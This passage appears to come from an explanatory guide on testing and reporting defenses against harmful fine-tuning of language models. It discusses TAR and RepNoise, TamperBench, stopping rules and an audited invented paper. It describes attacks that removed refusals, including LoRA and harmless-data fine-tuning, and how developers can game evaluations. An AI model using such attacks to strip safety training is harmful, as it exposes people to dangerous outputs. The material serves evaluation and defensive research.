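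8. **Design an attack for this defense.** Someone works out why the earlier attacks failed and whether the cause is easy to remove. This takes skilled labor more than computing power, and people who did not build the defense are likely to try harder.

The steps that apply depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is about accidental loss of safety, the evaluator can use ordinary data throughout and skip the last step. If it is about a service, steps 5 and 7 should vary only what a customer can control. If it is about open weights, the evaluator should follow all eight steps and also test attacks that don't involve fine-tuning.

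### When to stop

If the claim is that no attack within the limits will succeed, one success disproves it. An attack that works with only one seed in five still counts, since an attacker can run it five times. The evaluator should confirm the success with a second judge and by reading some of the replies, then stop testing. The developers can then narrow the claim or change the defense. If they change the defense, testing starts again from step 2 and has to include attacks they have not seen.

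Knowing when to stop is harder if no attack succeeds. Zloczower and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against the length of the attack and checking that doubling the length no longer helps. This check is useful but can mislead here, because some defenses are designed to create a stretch of training in which the attacker makes almost no progress. Suppose harmfulness is 0.05 after 500 steps, 0.06 after 1,000 and 0.40 after 2,000. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 steps because doubling from 500 had barely helped would have approved the defense.

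A safer rule is to continue until all of these are true:

- The longest run has reached the budget in the claim.
- The last doubling changed harmfulness by less than the spread between seeds.
- The second half of each search found nothing clearly worse than the first half.
- If the claim covers attackers, at least one attack designed for this defense has failed.

If money runs out earlier, the evaluator should lower the budget in the claim to the level tested. In either case, the finding is only that these attacks failed up to that budget, and someone with a better idea may still find an attack that succeeds within it.

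Claims about typical users need a different rule, because a single run can't establish or refute an average. The evaluator should fix the number of tasks and seeds in advance and run them all. Stopping as soon as the average looks good would favor lucky runs, just as keeping the best of twenty settings does.

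## Reporting a retention result and judging one in a paper

An evaluator may finish testing with hundreds of scores from different prompts, seeds and attacks, but the paper's abstract will probably give one or two. Readers can judge what those scores support only if the rest of the paper explains how the evaluator arrived at them.

### What a report should contain

| What to report | What a reader can then check |
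|---|---|
| Sources of the safety data, attack data, test prompts and judge, and the rules for filtering and splitting them | Whether the test resembles the training data |
| Prompts, tasks and attacks that guided the tuning, the number of settings tried, and all their scores | How much of the result could be selection luck |
| Scores for each prompt set and harm category, with the number of prompts | Whether the gain is limited to one kind of request |
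| Every attack with its settings, plus the mean and the worst result | Whether some attack defeats the defense |
| Number of seeds and the spread between them | Whether a difference is larger than the noise |
| Scores of the original model, and of an undefended model after the same attack | How much safety there was to lose, and how much the defense saved |
| Task accuracy, general ability and refusals of harmless requests | Whether the model is merely broken or refusing too much |
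| Code, defended weights and a sample of replies | Whether a bug or the judge produced the result |

Papers can easily leave out the score before the attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR in two versions, one for weapons knowledge and one for refusals. The main table for the refusal version gives attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench jailbreaks only after fine-tuning attacks, when it averaged 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An appendix table gives ASR before any fine-tuning attack, which was 31.4% with TAR and 14.7% without. TAR therefore lowered ASR by about 9 points after fine-tuning attacks, but raised it by about 17 points for people who use the model without attacking it this way. The developers explain that safety before an attack was not their priority, but a company choosing a model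 would want to see both scores.

Omitting the starting score can also make fine-tuning look more destructive than it was. In TamperBench, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.90 after the worst attack, among the highest of all the models, but its score was already 0.64 before the attack.

A worst-case score depends on how much capability the attacker is allowed to destroy, so a paper should report that limit next to the score. When Hossain and colleagues raised the allowed loss in MMLU-Pro accuracy from 10% to 20%, the worst-case scores rose, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

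Releasing code lets other people find mistakes that no description would reveal. Qi and colleagues discovered that RepNoise's attack code trained the model on padding, the filler that makes all examples in a batch equally long, as well as on the harmful answers. The code also selected harmful examples by the label of a single answer, although BeaverTails often has several answers to the same question, with conflicting labels. They could find these problems only because the code was public, so readers shouldn't conclude that a defense without public code has fewer bugs.

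### The mean, the worst case and TAR's 28 attacks

Suppose researchers test two defenses against ten attacks. Without a defense, every attack raises ASR to 95%.

| | ASR after nine similar attacks | ASR after a LoRA attack | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 3% each | 95% | 12.2% | 95% |
| Defense B | 15% each | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Defense A has the better mean, but it does nothing against an attacker who uses LoRA. Its developers could lower the mean further, to 7.6%, just by adding ten more variants of the attacks that A already resists.

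TAR's main result for biology was a mean of this kind. Averaged over 28 attacks, the protected model answered 31.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 57.2% for the model with the best rival defense.

Most of the attacks, as mentioned earlier, varied the training settings on one dataset:

| Text that the attacker trained on | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
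| Pile-Bio, a set of biology texts that TAR also used to build the defense | 20, two of them with LoRA |
| Other biology texts, held out from TAR's training | 4 |
| Harmless text | 2 |
| Pile-Bio, then harmless text | 2 |

Two of the 20 attacks in the first row have the same listed settings as attacks that TAR trained against, except that they run for 1,000 steps instead of 64. Another four used Adadelta or SGD as the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), with learning rates typical for AdamW, which most of the other attacks used. Adadelta and SGD normally need much higher rates, so these four attacks may have barely changed the model.

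Tamirisa and colleagues also added some attacks during development because those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. That is a good way to improve a defense, but it makes the attacks part of the tuning data.

The two LoRA attacks carry only 7% of the weight in the mean. If both had restored the full 70.5%, the other 26 attacks would have averaged 28.3%, given the published mean of 31.3%. Giving LoRA and full fine-tuning equal weight would then raise the mean to 49.4%. Neither weighting is correct, because nobody knows how often attackers would choose each method.

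The developers disclosed the LoRA failure in their analysis and in a chart, but someone who read only the abstract and the main table would have missed it.

The mean is still useful in security work. Hossain and colleagues report it alongside the worst case because it indicates how long an attacker might have to search for an attack that works. The gap between two versions of a model can also differ between the two measures. After malicious attacks, the chat version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and the base version 0.84, but their worst-case scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89.

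Selection luck affects worst-case scores too. If the scores of 28 equally strong attacks vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest will be about 6 points above the average, so a developer who tests more thoroughly will tend to report a worse number. Developers should report the number of attempts, rerun the worst attack with new seeds, and search equally hard for attacks on the undefended model.

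### Claims with stated limits

A TL-15 rating, the safe certification mentioned earlier, means only that a safe can resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, so the rating is still accurate if a burglar opens the safe with explosives.

In a similar claim about a model, the tools are the training methods and data, and the time is the number of steps. The claim also needs a definition of failure, such as an ASR above 20% in a model that keeps 90% of its original ability.

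The comparison with safes has limits. Someone who strips the refusals from a model can share the result with everyone, whereas opening one safe leaves the others locked. The attacker can also practice on any number of free copies of the model.

The TAR abstract says that "adversaries cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning." A version limited to the developers' own evidence would be longer:

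> We ran 26 full fine-tuning attacks of 1,000 or 5,000 steps, once each, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with TAR. After nearly all of them, accuracy on multiple-choice biosecurity questions stayed close to chance. TAR did not withstand either of the two LoRA attacks we ran. We tested only fine-tuning attacks. Before any attack, TAR lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.9%.

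Other researchers can see from this version what to try next. Since the attacks were "each run once", they could repeat them, which is how the later re-evaluation broke the defense.

A scoped claim can be accurate even when the protection it describes is of little use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A paper should therefore state its attack budget in money and time as well as in steps.

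### What developers report and what outsiders find

The same work updates the 2025 review mentioned earlier, which found that developers claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside tests had confirmed only several hundred. According to Casper and colleagues, models with ordinary safety training or unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge) fail within dozens of steps.

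That contrast mixes two units, because the developers' figures count harmful examples instead of steps. The TamperBench paper repeats the contrast but gives both sides in steps. A step is one update of the weights, using any number of examples. Processing 10,000 examples takes 2,500 steps in batches of 4, as in the re-evaluation of RepNoise, but only about 157 in batches of 64, as in most of the TAR attacks. At the larger batch size, 300 steps would process 19,200 examples, so part of the gap could come from the units alone.

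Cases where the units match suggest that much of the gap is real. TAR's developers reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues broke it with 1,000. RepNoise's developers reported resistance to 10,000 harmful examples, but 25 passes through 100 harmless examples (about 50 steps) largely undid the defense.

These are only two defenses, and outsiders have tested few of the others. Casper and colleagues also cite models that resisted thousands of steps because their developers had removed dangerous material from the original training data. Removing data seems to work for knowledge of a whole scientific field but not for refusals, so it is of little use for the methods discussed here.

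### Keeping tests fresh

Any test loses value once developers have tuned against it. There are several ways to slow this down, and each has a cost.

Public frameworks such as TamperBench make results comparable and let anyone rerun them, but a flaw in the framework affects every paper that uses it. SafeTuneBed, an earlier toolkit from Hossain and colleagues, calculated ASR by searching for refusal keywords, so every paper that relied on its ASR would have shared that method's errors.

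A public framework is also easy to tune against. Hossain and colleagues present TamperBench's search tools partly as a way to find better settings for defenses. Developers who use them that way and then report scores on the same attacks are testing on their tuning data. They should name the attacks they tuned against and add at least one attack and one prompt set from outside the framework. Having no common tests would probably be worse. Casper and colleagues warn that it encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

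A private prompt set keeps developers from training on the prompts, but somebody has to store it, run every test and earn the trust of people who can't inspect it. Outsiders found AdvBench's near-duplicates because AdvBench is public, and the same fault in a private set could go unnoticed for years. The prompts are also hard to keep secret when the model runs on a company's servers, since the company receives every prompt the first time anyone uses the set. Even if the prompts stay secret, developers who can submit many versions will learn from the scores.

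Writing new prompts every few months makes old leaks matter less, but people have to write and check each batch. Batches will also differ in difficulty, which can be measured by running the same undefended reference model on each one. Suppose a defended model's ASR rises from 6% on the old prompts to 12% on the new ones. If the reference model's ASR rises from 40% to 80%, the defense prevented 85% of harmful answers both times, and the new prompts are simply harder. If the reference model stays at 40%, the share prevented has fallen from 85% to 70%, which suggests that the defense had overfitted the old prompts.

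An outside red team can design attacks for a particular defense, which no fixed set of tests can do. The team needs skilled people and, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), full access to the weights and internal states of an open-weight model. The framework calls for worst-case tests that cover much more than fine-tuning, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantization (storing them less precisely) and merging with other models. Few teams could do all of this for even one defense, and new defenses appear faster than red teams can examine them.

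Researchers can reasonably develop a method on public frameworks, run the final test on new or private prompts, and reserve red teams for defenses that claim to stop attackers.

### Auditing an invented paper

Suppose a paper claims that its new defense "keeps customers' models safe under harmful fine-tuning". On a test of 500 prompts, the model's ASR was 2% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it was 62% without the defense and 4% with it. By these figures, the defense prevented 97% of the increase. A reader works through the paper's unusually complete appendix.

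| Check | What the reader finds | ASR without → with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | The 62% comes from an older paper that trained for longer. Under the new paper's own attack, the undefended model scores 45%. | 45% → 4% |
| Data sources | 350 of the prompts come from the collection that supplied the safety mix. The defended model fails on 3 of those and on 17 of the other 150. | 47% → 11% on the 150 |
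| Tuning and seeds | The developers tried 24 settings on these prompts, with one seed each, and published the best score. Five new seeds give a higher average. | 46% → 15% |
| Judge | A second judge and human raters find harmful replies that the first judge missed, mostly from the defended model. | 48% → 18% |
| Categories | The 150 prompts cover five categories equally. Four of them do well, but fraud does not. | 47% → 10% on four, 53% → 50% on fraud |
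| Harmless requests | The defended model refuses 31% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The original model refused 8%. | Unchanged, but some of the drop may come from refusing more of everything |
| Stronger attack | The main test used 10% harmful data. The appendix also tries 30%, on all 500 prompts. | 60% → 38% |

The undefended model scores about the same on the 150 unrelated prompts as on the full set, so those prompts aren't noticeably harder. Overlap between the other prompts and the safety mix is therefore the likelier reason that the defended model has a higher ASR on these 150.

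After the judge check, the defense prevented 30 points of the 46-point loss, or 65%. That is much less than 97% but still a substantial benefit. With 150 prompts, the 18% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Fraud has only 30 prompts, so the reader can't rule out a moderate benefit there.

The result with 30% harmful data matters most for the paper's claim, because customers of a fine-tuning service choose their own data. The 38% is probably also too low, since most of the 500 prompts resemble the safety mix. Without the appendix's test at 30%, readers would have no evidence about shares of harmful data above 10%.

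The paper's evidence supports a claim like this:

> We fine-tuned one model on math problems with 10% harmful data. On 150 prompts from a different source than the safety mix, our defense lowered ASR, averaged over five seeds, from 48% to 18%. We found no clear benefit for fraud requests. Refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 8% to 31%. With 30% harmful data, ASR was 38% on a test that favors our method, so we do not claim protection against customers who choose their data to remove refusals.
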